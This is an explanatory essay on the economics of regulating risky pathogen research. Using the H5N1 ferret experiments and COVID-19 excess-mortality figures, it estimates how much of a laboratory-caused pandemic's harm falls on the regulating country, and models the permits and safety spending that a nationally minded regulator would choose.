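# Why pandemic risk is only partly external to the regulating country

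## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

Laboratories study dangerous pathogens to prepare for pandemics, but a laboratory accident could start one. The argument over who should weigh that risk took its present shape in 2011, when two research groups produced strains of H5N1 avian influenza that spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers commonly use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people who caught it, probably from birds, but it did not pass from person to person. The researchers wanted to know whether it could acquire that ability in nature.

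Ron Fouchier led one group, at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo, led the other. The United States government funded both, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. Biosafety reviewers at Fouchier's institution approved his work, and *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* adds that the people who approved the two protocols believed they fit American, Dutch and international plans for influenza research. There was little other guidance. The United States had no general policy on research that creates or enhances pandemic pathogens, as the RAND analyst Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The American advisory board that reviewed the two papers saw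 them only after the work was done.

Many more people were exposed to the risk than made the decisions about it. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, include laboratory workers and members of the public in any country among those who could be harmed by an accident. This led to the complaint, which Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, found across the ethical literature, that scientists were imposing serious risks on people who had neither consented nor had an adequate say.

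Governments oversee this kind of work mainly through funding agencies, which can refuse a grant or attach conditions to it. Epstein shows that American rules since 2013 have all described the research that triggers extra scrutiny, listed principles that the proposal must satisfy, and required a review by officials above the agency that wants to fund it. Privately funded work falls outside those rules. Review boards range from a university's own biosafety committee to national panels, some of which can only advise. Biosafety levels grade a laboratory's containment, and level 4 is the strictest. Fouchier's team worked at an enhanced level 3. Some critics thought this too low, but defenders replied that the extra precautions, including staff vaccination, made it effectively level 4. Licences can bind a laboratory regardless of who funds it. The American Select Agent Regulations, which Wolinetz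 (2024) dates to 2003 in Senate testimony, require laboratories to register before they hold certain listed pathogens. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could publish.

Each of these instruments belongs to a particular country, but the risk crosses borders. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people whom the decision-maker does not take into account. Definitions vary slightly, in ways that matter for pandemics. d'Arge (1975), in *On the Economics of Transnational Environmental Externalities*, wrote of interdependencies that neither markets nor agreements between the affected parties take into account. Dasgupta (2024), in *Human Institutions and Ecological Systems, 1*, defines externalities as unaccounted-for consequences for others, where "unaccounted-for" means that nobody engaged beforehand with the people affected. A regulator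 who cares a great deal about foreigners but never consults them therefore imposes an externality on them under Dasgupta's definition, but not under the first definition, because the regulator has considered the harm to them. The first definition suits a question about how much harm a regulator counts.

Home harm is the part of a catastrophe's damage that falls inside the regulating country, and foreign harm is the part that falls outside it. Write H for the first and F for the second. The home share of harm, s, is then

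s = H / (H + F)

and lies between 0 and 1. It is always the share of some particular country. In the ferret case there were at least two candidates for "the regulating country", since the United States paid for an experiment that the Netherlands hosted, and each had its own s.

### One-way and two-way harm

When a factory empties its waste into a river just above a border, the damage travels downstream, so s is close to zero and the factory's own government has no selfish reason to step in. D'Arge gives a real case, in which salt from American farms entered the Colorado River and reduced farm productivity in Mexico. He expected important one-way cases to end with the victim paying the polluter, since nobody can force a sovereign state to pay damages.

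Pandemic risk is "two-way" in the sense that one accident, in one country, can start a pandemic that hurts that country along with everyone else. The label can mislead, because the economic literature uses a similar term, "reciprocal", for harm that several parties each do to the others. Pearson (2000), in *International Environmental Externalities*, classifies cross-border harm first by whether it is unidirectional or reciprocal. The standard reciprocal case is the common pasture that Dasgupta (1989) describes in *The Environment as a Commodity*, where each herder who adds a cow leaves less grass for all the others.

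The pasture has both properties, since the extra cow also eats grass that its owner's other cattle could have had. But a country can suffer from its own actions without facing equal damage from its neighbours. Dasgupta gives the example of Brazil clearing forest, which leaves more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. This harms Brazil, but far less than it harms the world as a whole, so he expected Brazil to clear its forest faster than would be best for the world. He classed this damage as "somewhat unilateral", even though part of it fell on Brazil.

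Pathogen research is probably closer to the Brazilian forest than to the pasture. A country without a laboratory of this kind can suffer from an accident abroad but has no comparable risk of its own that it could offer to reduce in return. Dasgupta thought mutual restraint plausible only where the stakes are roughly equal for all parties. Where they are not, he proposed paying the country that does the damage to do less of it. A country therefore has a reason to take care because a pandemic that starts there will harm it too, but this alone does not make it easy for countries to reach an agreement.

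### Three layers of undercounting

People can mean at least three things when they say that pathogen research imposes uncounted costs, and the arguments for the three are different.

A laboratory may ignore harm to its own town and nation. Farquhar and colleagues argue that grant reviewers look mostly at direct financial costs, and that economic theory predicts decision-makers will take too much risk when they do not bear it themselves. Their example is the 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright in England, caused by poorly maintained drainage. The government paid for the slaughter of livestock, farmers lost business and consumers faced higher food prices. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any specific party had been negligent. Even a clear liability rule would have limits, since many universities insure themselves and could never pay for a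 catastrophe. Farquhar and colleagues propose that laboratories buy liability insurance, or pay a charge based on an official estimate of the risk, so that the price of research includes the expected harm. The insurance would need a cap for a full-scale pandemic, because the losses would bankrupt the largest reinsurers.

Suppose that a government adopts the charge and sets it perfectly for harm at home. Every expected death among its citizens then costs the laboratory money, so the laboratory behaves as the nation would wish, but deaths abroad still cost it nothing. This is the second layer, in which the nation ignores foreign harm. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* says that a pandemic caused by research would affect everyone, not just the country that funded or approved the work. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research centre at Oxford, argued that reducing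 the risk of disasters in general is a global public good, meaning that all countries benefit whoever pays, and that individual nations therefore tend to spend too little on it.

The third layer concerns future generations, which d'Arge already listed among the parties whose preferences a decision can neglect. How much this adds depends on the catastrophe. A speech that the Australian Treasury (2026) published distinguishes extinction from shocks after which populations rebuild. For disasters short of extinction, the extra loss can be fairly modest. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a catastrophe in 2035 that kills at least five billion people, and calculate that about 80 per cent of the American life-years saved by preventing it would belong to Americans already alive in 2025. Extinction differs because it would also remove every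 generation that might have followed.

Let L be the part of H that the laboratory bears, and let G be the loss to later generations. The first layer leaves out H − L, the second leaves out F and the third leaves out G. A country could correct any one of these omissions without correcting the other two. The claim that pandemic risk is only partly external is about the second omission, that is, how much of H + F a national regulator has reason to count.

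### The argument in three steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. A pandemic caused by a laboratory accident would strike the regulator's own population.
2. A national regulator gives full weight to harm at home.
3. So the regulator underweights only the foreign share of the harm.

Step 1 concerns where the harm would fall if an accident happened, not how likely an accident is. This is useful because people can agree on s even if they deeply disagree about the likelihood. Selgelid reports one estimate of between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent for each laboratory-year (one laboratory working for one year), and another, by Fouchier about his own precautions, of one pandemic in 33 billion years.

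For step 1 to be true, the pathogen must spread widely enough to reach the regulating country, and that country must lack private protection, such as a vaccine that it holds and others do not. The first condition seems easy to meet when the laboratory is in the regulating country. It is less certain for a distant funder, as the United States was for the Dutch experiment, because the outbreak would begin elsewhere and might end there. Past accidents include both local and worldwide outbreaks. Koblentz (2024), in testimony to the Senate, notes that laboratory exposures caused the last known cases of smallpox in 1978 and of SARS in 2004, and that both viruses reached only a small number of people outside the laboratory. He also judges that a faulty live vaccine or a vaccine trial likely caused the influenza pandemic of 1977–78. The harm from a small escape falls almost entirely on the host country,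 so s is close to 1, but s is much lower in a worldwide outbreak. The home share therefore tends to be smallest in the accidents that people fear most, and an estimate of s based on ordinary laboratory accidents would be far too high for them.

In step 2, "full weight" means that the regulator treats an expected death at home from a rare pandemic as seriously as an expected death from any other cause it regulates. To do that, it needs authority over the dangerous work, a usable estimate of the risk, and enough independence from the people who want the work to go ahead. It may lack any of these. Rules tied to public grants do not cover private laboratories. Selgelid records the worry that a narrow group of scientists, some with conflicts of interest, has dominated the decisions. If a regulator adopts the laboratory's own judgement of the risk, it also adopts the laboratory's undercounting,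 and the first layer reappears inside the second. Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States spends far too little on preventing catastrophes even if only American lives count. If they are right, step 2 is false of that government, and the word "only" must be removed from step 3.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) justifies its ban on funding the most dangerous experiments by their potential to "significantly endanger Americans". This wording is consistent with concern about harm at home, but a stated reason is weak evidence of how much weight officials give to that harm.

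The conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that governments count deaths abroad for less than deaths at home. Neither (1) nor (2) implies this, and it is a factual claim whose truth could vary between countries. If a government gave foreign deaths full weight, step 3 would not apply to it.

With that premise added, and with steps 1 and 2 granted, the conclusion follows, but it doesn't show how large the error is. Suppose that s, the share of the harm that falls at home, is one tenth, and that the regulator fully counts harm at home but ignores harm abroad. It will then treat an accident that kills ten million people as though it killed one million. If harm were distributed by population alone, every country except China and India would have a share smaller than one tenth. A regulator with a tenth of the harm at home still has some reason to run an oversight system, unlike the government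 in the case of the factory on the river, which counts almost none of the damage. Whether that reason is strong enough also depends on the benefits of the research, which may be unevenly distributed too. The bioethicist Alta Charo, whom Selgelid quotes, expects them to go disproportionately to wealthier people and countries, where access to health care is better. If so, a rich country that considers only its own gains and losses could approve an experiment whose risks outweigh its benefits for most of the people it endangers.

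## How much of a pandemic's harm falls on the regulating country

If a new pathogen killed the same fraction of people everywhere, each country's share of the deaths would equal its share of the world's population. That is about 4 per cent for the United States, 17 per cent for China and 0.2 per cent for the Netherlands, which hosted Fouchier's ferret experiment. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that the 1918 influenza killed 1 per cent of the world's people, which would be 75 million in the population of 2020. Spread evenly, those deaths would include about 3 million in the United States, nearly 13 million in China and 150,000 in the Netherlands. The Dutch deaths would be only one in 500 of those worldwide, but close to the number of people who die in the Netherlands from all causes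 in a year.

Real pandemics kill a larger share of people in some countries than in others, partly because countries differ in the age of their populations, their health care, their government's response and when the pathogen arrives. COVID-19 is the best-measured case, and we can use it to test the first step of the argument regardless of the virus's origin.

### COVID-19 deaths in the United States and China

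Official counts of COVID-19 deaths are a poor guide because many countries tested few people. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. Msemburi's team estimated them for the World Health Organization (WHO) for 2020 and 2021. Only about half of the world's countries had monthly national death records, so the team used a statistical model to estimate the rest. They put excess deaths worldwide at 14.83 million, with a 95 per cent range of 13.23 to 16.58 million. The United States had an estimated 932,000 (887,000 to 978,000), or 6.3 per cent of the total. That share stays between about 5 and 7 per cent even if the low end of one range is paired with the high end of the other.

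Later work gives much the same result. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* counts deaths from COVID-19 itself through the end of 2023. It estimates 18.0 million deaths worldwide (17.2 to 18.7 million) and 1.21 million in the United States (1.10 to 1.27 million), or 6.7 per cent of the total. The least certain world total comes from a machine-learning model described in The Economist's *The pandemic's true death toll*. According to Our World in Data's *Excess mortality during the Coronavirus pandemic (COVID-19)*, that model puts excess deaths at two to four times the confirmed count. Confirmed deaths had reached 7.0 million by the end of 2023, so the model implies very roughly 14 to 28 million deaths, of which 1.21 million American deaths would be between 4 and 9 per cent.

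Most of this uncertainty comes from deaths outside the United States. In India, the largest example, Msemburi and colleagues estimate 4.74 million excess deaths over two years, with a range from 3.31 to 6.45 million, while the *Global burden* study estimates 3.08 million COVID-19 deaths over four years. A country with good death records can therefore know its own losses quite precisely and still be unsure of its share of the global total.

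The American share was above the population share on nearly all of these figures. Age explains some of the gap, because COVID-19 was far deadlier for old people and the United States has an older population than the world as a whole. Wealth should have narrowed the gap. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic* pooled results for 79 countries and found about 76 excess deaths per 100,000 people in high-income countries and 150 in upper-middle-income ones. But the United States did badly for a rich country. *Lessons learned and lessons missed* covers 40 industrialised countries in the year to February 2021, before mass vaccination. It attributes 623,100 excess deaths (521,200 to 750,700) to the United States, which is 44 per cent of the group's total, although the country had only about a third of the group's people.

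The American share of the world's excess deaths also fell between 2020 and 2021. Our World in Data gives roughly 480,000 American excess deaths for 2020, which is 11 per cent of the 4.47 million that WHO estimated for the world that year. Subtracting them from WHO's two-year American figure leaves about 450,000 for 2021, or 4 per cent of a world total of 10.36 million. The two sources use different baselines, so the split between years is approximate, but the direction is clear enough. American deaths barely fell, and the share dropped mainly because a catastrophic wave hit India in the middle of 2021.

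China's share of reported COVID-19 deaths, by contrast, was 100 per cent in January 2020 but fell after the government contained the outbreak. Li (2025), in *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China during the COVID-19*, reports that deaths in three Wuhan districts were 56 per cent higher than predicted in the first three months of 2020, while overall mortality did not rise elsewhere in the country. For 2020 and 2021, the official count was 4,820 deaths, while an academic estimate that Li cites is 17,900 excess deaths (range 7,540 to 30,100). Even the academic estimate is only about 0.1 per cent of the world total, although China has 17 per cent of the world's people.

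China kept its losses low with its zero-COVID policy of mass testing, regional lockdowns and quarantine for arrivals. The government abandoned the policy on 7 December 2022, and within weeks around nine in ten people in mainland China had caught the virus. Fung, Liang and colleagues found four national estimates of the excess deaths that followed, ranging from 0.71 million to 1.87 million (*Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID*, 2026). Officials had confirmed about 81,000 deaths in hospitals.

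None of the four research teams had access to official death registers. They worked from obituaries, internet searches or a survey of deaths in people's families, and Fung and colleagues judged all four studies to be at high risk of bias. The highest estimate, in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), covers only people aged 30 and over and ranges from 0.71 to 4.43 million. WHO's *world health statistics 2026 a visual summary* (2026) gives 22.1 million excess deaths worldwide from 2020 to 2023. The four central estimates for China are between 3 and 8 per cent of that total. Only the upper end of Xiao's range would bring China's share of the deaths up to its share of the world's population.

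Another reading of China's record is even more favourable. *Inferring China’s excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* uses searches for mourning and funeral terms to infer that about 1.48 million fewer people than expected died during the zero-COVID period. After subtracting deaths in the later surge, it estimates that China saved 767,000 lives overall. Home harm, measured in deaths, would then be negative, and a home share between 0 and 1 would no longer make sense. Relying on this result would be unwise, because it depends heavily on the number of deaths expected in a normal year and on search habits staying the same. It does show that a country can lose very little from a pandemic that first broke out in one of its own cities.

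### The same deaths counted in money

Government cost-benefit analysis usually assigns each death avoided a monetary value, called the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. American agencies have recently used about 13 million dollars. At that value, the 932,000 excess deaths of 2020 and 2021 cost the United States about 12 trillion dollars, not counting lost output.

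People in poorer countries can afford to pay less for safety, so analysts often scale the value to national income. Suppose that the scaling is proportional and that a pathogen kills the same fraction of people everywhere. The home share in money is then

home population × home income per person / world income

which is simply the country's share of world income. At market exchange rates that is about 26 per cent for the United States, 17 per cent for China and 1 per cent for the Netherlands. China's share hardly changes because its income per person is near the world average. The American share is six times as large as the one by population. (It is nearer 15 per cent if one adjusts incomes for the lower prices in poorer countries.)

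The American share is even higher when calculated from actual COVID-19 deaths, which were not spread evenly across countries. Average income in the United States is about eight times the average elsewhere, so under this method one American death counts as much as about eight deaths elsewhere. The United States had 6.3 per cent of the deaths, so it would have borne about 35 per cent of the loss.

| Share of the world total | United States | China |
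| --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 4% | 17% |
| Pandemic deaths, 2020–21 | 6% | about 0.1% |
| Pandemic deaths, 2020–23 | 7% | perhaps 3–8% |
| Income, at market exchange rates | 26% | 17% |

The regulating country's share rises from 6 per cent of deaths to 35 per cent of harm measured in money entirely because the monetary measure assigns a lower value to each foreign death. If an analyst valued every death at 13 million dollars, the two shares would be equal. Valuing foreign deaths less makes a national regulator's omission of harm abroad look small.

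A regulator who counts only harm to citizens would add the economic losses at home to the deaths at home, valued at the national rate. An American agency applies one value to all Americans, whatever they earn, and does not need to value foreign deaths. For an outsider estimating how much harm that agency has missed, the country's share of deaths is the better measure. Lost output is different because a rich country does lose more dollars.

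Deaths are also an imperfect unit, because a death at 80 removes fewer years of life than a death at 30. In 2020 and 2021 COVID-19 killed more people in their early seventies than in any other five-year age group. Influenza pandemics usually hit younger people harder than COVID-19 did, as Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues point out in *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, and the ferret experiments were on influenza. An accident with such a strain would probably shift some of the harm from ageing rich countries towards younger ones, so the American share for COVID-19 may overstate what the American share would be.

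### Small escapes and worldwide outbreaks

Most laboratory escapes have caused far smaller outbreaks than the COVID-19 pandemic. In spring 2004, two researchers at the national virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, apparently at work. One of them, a graduate student, travelled home to Anhui province while ill. Her mother nursed her, caught the virus and died. A nurse who had treated the student in Beijing also fell ill and infected others. Nine people caught the disease, all in China, and only the mother died. Health workers traced and monitored hundreds of contacts, and the outbreak was over within weeks. Apart from some alarm abroad, China bore all of the harm, and it tightened its laboratory rules later that year.

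The same virus had travelled much further in 2003, when it spread naturally. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues) describes how one guest at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten others, six of whom then took international flights. Outbreaks began in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto within days. SARS killed 774 people before it was brought under control. Mainland China had 349 of those deaths, or 45 per cent, and Hong Kong had 299, which brings the combined share to 84 per cent.

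In 1977 an H1N1 influenza strain reappeared after an absence of about twenty years and spread worldwide. It was so similar to strains from the early 1950s that it had probably been stored frozen since then. Researchers still debate whether it came from a laboratory accident or, as Koblentz thinks likely, from a vaccine or a vaccine trial. Most of the people who fell ill were under about 25, because older people had been exposed to similar strains before. A common estimate is 700,000 deaths worldwide. The Soviet Union reported the strain first, but the earliest known cases were in northern China. There is no dependable count by country, so the home share can only be estimated from population. It is about 22 per cent if the responsible country was China and 6 per cent if it was the Soviet Union, so most of the harm fell abroad in either case.

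These outbreaks fit a simple formula. Let p be a country's share of the world's population, and let r be the death rate at home divided by the death rate abroad. Then

s = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

While an outbreak stays within the regulating country, that country's share of the deaths, s, is 1, and the ratio of its death rate to the death rate abroad, r, is infinite. As the pathogen spreads to other countries, r falls. If people everywhere become equally likely to die, r is 1 and s equals p, the country's share of the world's population. In 2020 and 2021, r was about 1.5 for the United States and less than one hundredth for China.

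A country's own losses can rise even as its share of the total harm falls. China lost one person in 2004, when its share was 100 per cent, and probably around a million from COVID-19, when its share was well under a tenth. So the first step of the argument is strongest for the worst accidents, in the sense that they kill the most people at home.

This affects how a regulator should average the home share of deaths across escapes. Suppose that, of a hundred escapes from American laboratories, 99 kill one local person each and one kills ten million people worldwide, 4 per cent of them American. The average of the hundred home shares is 99 per cent, but Americans make up only 4 per cent of all the people killed, and the worldwide outbreak causes more than 99.9 per cent of the American deaths. A regulator estimating expected harm should use the 4 per cent figure.

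The numbers in that example are invented, but natural pandemics also concentrate their harm in rare events. Madhav and colleagues estimate that respiratory pandemics will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, although an event as deadly as COVID-19 has only a 2 to 3 per cent chance of starting in any given year. Their model leaves out laboratory accidents. If those deaths were spread across countries in proportion to population, about 100,000 a year would be American.

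### Can a country keep the harm abroad?

New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020, eliminated local transmission and reopened in stages during 2022, after most adults had been vaccinated. Msemburi and colleagues list it with Australia and Japan as countries where excess mortality stayed low throughout 2020 and 2021. For Oceania as a whole, *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic* found 32 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected (range 4 to 61 fewer). The restrictions probably also reduced deaths by suppressing influenza. New Zealand has about 0.06 per cent of the world's population, and on these figures its share of the deaths was roughly zero.

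Being an island helped, but it wasn't essential. South Korea has a land border that almost nobody can cross, which has much the same effect. Sharma and colleagues credit South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan with recognising sooner than most that people without symptoms could spread the virus. Early vaccination can also increase the share of harm that falls abroad. Msemburi and colleagues note that in 2021 infections outpaced vaccination in many populous countries that had so far escaped the worst. This is probably part of why the American share fell that year, though hundreds of thousands of people in the United States still died after its vaccination campaign began.

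New Zealand had an advantage that the host of a leaking laboratory would lack, because the virus started somewhere else. Closing the border doesn't stop a pathogen that is already in the country, so New Zealand's success is better evidence of how a distant funder would fare, like the United States in the Dutch experiment, than of how the Netherlands would. The host would have to eliminate an outbreak at home, as China did in Wuhan, and then keep the virus from coming back. China managed this for almost three years, which is the best evidence that a host can escape most of the deaths for a long time.

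China's controls did not hold off COVID deaths permanently. China had fully vaccinated a billion people by September 2021, but with domestic vaccines that worked less well against the later Omicron variant, and it never authorised the foreign mRNA vaccines for its own citizens. When the controls ended, the deaths came within a couple of months. Shielding gives a country time, and how many lives it saves depends on how the country uses it.

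A country would have less of an advantage over others if the pathogen spread faster. Li cites an estimate that infections in China doubled every 1.6 days in December 2022. At that rate, noticing an outbreak sixteen days late multiplies the infections about a thousandfold. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, whereas the Chinese wave infected most of the country in about five weeks. Unless a country had stockpiled a vaccine that happened to work, priority access to vaccines would not help it, and its share of the deaths would move towards its share of the population.

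The effect of a deadlier pathogen is harder to predict. SARS killed nearly a tenth of the people known to have caught it, and health workers still contained it, partly because patients were most infectious once they were visibly ill. Governments and citizens would also accept stricter controls against a disease that killed one patient in ten. But if such a disease spread before symptoms appeared, infected people would be harder to identify, and each border failure would kill many more people than one did with COVID-19. A country with closed borders would also still need dockers, drivers and nurses to go to work. A regulator deciding on an experiment can't know which of these pathogens it would face. The disputed experiments make strains that spread more easily, so it would be rash to count on closed borders protecting the country as they protected New Zealand.

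A pandemic can harm a country's economy even if the infection never reaches it. In early February 2020, before South Korea had any large outbreak, Hyundai stopped its car production there because Chinese factories had closed and could not supply wiring. New Zealand kept the virus out but lost nearly all of its international tourism, which had been its largest export. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020. A shielded country's share of the economic loss can be far larger than its share of the deaths. Estimates that count only deaths omit these losses and the cost of the controls themselves. Dutch exports are worth around four fifths of the country's national income. If a virus escaped from a Dutch laboratory and shut down the country's foreign customers, the Dutch would suffer a large economic loss even if nobody in the Netherlands died.

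## What a regulator who counts only its own citizens would decide

A regulator that ignores all harm abroad can still reach the right decision about an experiment, depending on where the benefits of the research fall and who pays for safety. The regulator considered here gives full weight to effects on its own citizens and none to effects on anyone else. Actual governments may do better or worse.

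### Permits

Suppose a laboratory asks for permission to run an experiment. Let q be the probability per year that the work causes a pandemic, and let D be the damage that the pandemic would do to the whole world. Let B be the yearly value of the research to the whole world. A regulator who counted everyone would approve if

B > qD

A national regulator counts only its own country's part of each side. If b is the home share of the benefit, and s is still the home share of the harm, it approves if

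bB > sqD

which is the same as (b/s)B > qD. It therefore decides as a world-minded regulator would after multiplying the benefits by b/s. When b equals s, the two regulators always agree. The national one has ignored most of the harm, but it has ignored the same fraction of the benefit.

For example, suppose the research is worth $100 million to the world and its expected harm, qD, is $150 million, so the world would be better off without it. A country with 4 per cent of both the benefit and the harm compares $4 million with $6 million and refuses. If the country instead receives 12 per cent of the benefit, it compares $12 million with $6 million and approves. A country can also refuse research that would benefit the world. If the expected harm is only $30 million, and the country bears 4 per cent of it but receives 1 per cent of the benefit, it compares $1 million with $1.2 million and refuses,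 even though the research is worth more than three times its expected harm.

So a small s does not by itself make a regulator lax. A regulator that counts only a tenth of the deaths will still issue the right permits if it also counts only a tenth of the benefits.

Even when the ratio is lopsided, the two regulators often reach the same decision. In the extreme case where the country keeps the entire benefit (b = 1), both approve the project if B is greater than qD and refuse it if B is less than sqD, because the expected harm at home alone then exceeds the benefit. They disagree only when B is between sqD and qD. With invented values of $100 million for B, $10 trillion for D and 0.04 for s, they disagree when q, the yearly probability of a pandemic, is between 10 and 250 in a million.

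Selgelid reports estimates of that probability below, inside and above this band. Fouchier's is so low that both regulators would approve. At 0.01 per cent for each laboratory-year only the national regulator would approve, and at 0.1 per cent both would refuse. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of tens of millions, whereas ignoring foreigners moves the threshold in this example by a factor of 25. People who disagree about whether to permit such an experiment therefore probably disagree mostly about q.

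### Who benefits from pathogen research

Nobody has a good estimate of B. The United States government commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to weigh the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, and Gryphon quantified the accident risk but described the benefits only in words. Farquhar and colleagues think the benefits are so uncertain that analysts cannot even list the possible scenarios. The home share, b, may be easier to judge than B because it depends on who would gain, not how much.

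The main benefit supporters claim is better preparation for natural pandemics. If the research saved lives in a natural pandemic, those lives would be spread across countries roughly as deaths from an accident would be, which suggests that b is close to s. Published knowledge also spreads easily. When scientists reconstructed the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, critics complained of vague promises about future benefits. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the scientists later argued that the work had helped manage the 2009 influenza pandemic. Any such help was available to every country whose health officials could read the papers.

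Other benefits stay closer to the laboratory. The host country gets jobs, trained staff, prestige and perhaps patents, and if the work leads to a vaccine, its citizens may be near the front of the queue. Let m be the part of the benefit that stays at home in this way, and suppose that the rest spreads across countries exactly as the harm does. Then

b = m + (1 − m)s

If s is 0.04 and only a tenth of the benefit stays at home, b is about 0.14, and the regulator in effect multiplies the benefits by 3.4. If the country has the Netherlands' share of the world's population, 0.2 per cent, and a tenth of the benefit still stays at home, the regulator multiplies them by about 50. A small host country can therefore be very biased towards approval even when most of the benefit goes abroad.

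However, an accident would start in the host country, while the natural pandemic that the research might help with would probably start elsewhere. The host may therefore bear more of the harm from an accident than it would gain from better preparation.

Anyone estimating the ratio also has to measure b and s in the same unit. The American share of COVID-19 harm was about 6 per cent in deaths but about 35 per cent in money. If the United States received 26 per cent of the benefit in money, in line with its share of world income, dividing that by its share of deaths would give a ratio of about 4, while dividing it by its share of harm in money would give about 0.7. The apparent bias towards approval in the first calculation comes entirely from mixing the units.

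A refusal may also fail to stop the experiment. Farquhar and colleagues warn that strict rules in some countries could move research to countries that manage the risk less well, although they expect many researchers to want to stay at the best laboratories. A regulator who counts everyone would worry about this too, but the national regulator has an extra reason to approve the experiment, because if the laboratory moved abroad, the country would lose the jobs and prestige and its citizens would still face much of the risk.

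### How much safety to buy

Even if b equals s, a national regulator will choose too little safety, because it counts the whole cost of safety measures but only a fraction s of the gain. The host country pays for the air filters, training and inspections, but most of the people these protect live elsewhere.

To find the size of the error, we need to know how quickly money reduces the risk. Let x be yearly spending on safety, and suppose that

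q = q₀ · exp(−x/k)

Here q₀ is the risk when nobody spends anything on safety, and k measures how expensive it is to reduce the risk. Each additional k dollars divides the risk by about 2.7, so dividing it by ten costs about 2.3k. The national regulator chooses x to minimise its country's total cost, which is the spending plus the expected harm at home:

x + s · D · q₀ · exp(−x/k)

At the minimum, one more dollar of spending would reduce the expected harm at home by exactly one dollar. Setting the derivative to zero gives

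q = k / (sD)

x = k · ln(s · q₀ · D / k)

For a regulator who counts everyone, s is replaced by 1 in both formulas.

The numbers in this example are all invented. Without safety spending, the laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage. The value of k is $10 million, and the country bears 4 per cent of the harm.

| Each year | Regulator counts everyone | Regulator counts only citizens |
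| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety spending | $69 million | $37 million |
| Chance of a pandemic | 1 in a million | 25 in a million |
| Expected harm worldwide | $10 million | $250 million |
| Expected harm at home | $0.4 million | $10 million |

The national regulator spends about half as much as one that counts everyone in the world, and accepts 25 times the risk. It still reduces the risk by a factor of 40, so it is hardly negligent, but most of the remaining harm falls on people it doesn't count. If the country spent the other $32 million, the world's expected harm would fall by $240 million. Only $9.6 million of that benefit would go to its own citizens, so the country would lose about $23 million a year by doing what is best for the world.

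With this risk curve, the national regulator accepts 1/s times the ideal risk and spends k · ln(1/s) less than the ideal amount, however large the catastrophe. If the pandemic did $100 trillion of damage, the ideal spending would be $92 million, and the national regulator would spend $60 million and still accept 25 times the ideal risk.

A regulator in a small country would make a much worse decision. The Netherlands would bear 0.2 per cent of the harm, so its regulator would spend $7 million a year and accept a risk of 500 in a million. A country that would bear less than 0.1 per cent of the harm would spend nothing.

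The exponential curve is only a guess. It implies that the tenth improvement to a laboratory cuts the risk by the same proportion as the first, but the cheap and effective measures may run out. Suppose instead that q = q₀ / (1 + x/k), with the same values as before. The first $10 million still halves the risk, but reducing it to a hundredth now takes $990 million. The world-minded regulator spends $306 million and accepts a risk of 32 in a million, while the national one spends $53 million and accepts 158 in a million. The national regulator's risk is now only five times the world-minded regulator's, but its choice costs the world about $1 billion a year, up from about $210 million under the exponential curve, because safety costs more and a lot of risk remains in either case.

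Alternatively, a single repair might remove nearly all the danger, as mending the drains at Pirbright might have prevented the foot-and-mouth outbreak there. If such a repair cost $15 million a year and removed the whole risk in the example, a country with 4 per cent of the harm would save $400 million and the Netherlands would save $20 million. Both would pay for it even if they counted only their own citizens. Ignoring foreign harm therefore matters little for measures that are obviously worth their cost, and much more for the expensive last steps in reducing risk.

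The level of safety also affects which experiments deserve a permit. In the table's example, a laboratory that meets only the national standard costs the world $287 million a year in safety spending and expected harm, while one that meets the higher standard costs $79 million. Research that brings the world $200 million a year in benefits is therefore worth doing only at the higher standard. A country that received 30 per cent of the benefit would approve it at the national standard, because its gain of $60 million exceeds its own cost of $47 million. Stricter safety is a better remedy here than a ban, which would prevent research that could be done at an acceptable risk.

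The charge on risky research that Farquhar and colleagues propose could bring about the higher standard only if it covered harm abroad. At the national level of safety in the table, the charge would be $10 million a year if based on harm at home and $250 million if based on all harm. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) leaves open whether a country should keep the money from such a charge or share it internationally, given that the risks are global.

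### When one country has enough reason to act

The spending rule is a version of one that the economist Mancur Olson derived in the 1960s for public goods. Olson showed that a group member acting independently keeps buying the good until its own share of the group's gain from one more unit equals the cost of that unit. For laboratory safety, that share is the home share s.

Olson also argued that a member will buy some of the good if its share of the group's gain is larger than the total cost divided by that gain. In the example, spending $37 million reduces the world's expected harm from $10 billion to $250 million. The cost is about 0.4 per cent of the gain, so a country that receives 4 per cent of the gain benefits greatly even if it pays the whole cost. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". This is the strongest theoretical support for the view that a pandemic is a less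 severe regulatory problem than factory waste flowing across a border, because the regulating country will buy a good deal of protection even without a treaty or any concern for foreigners.

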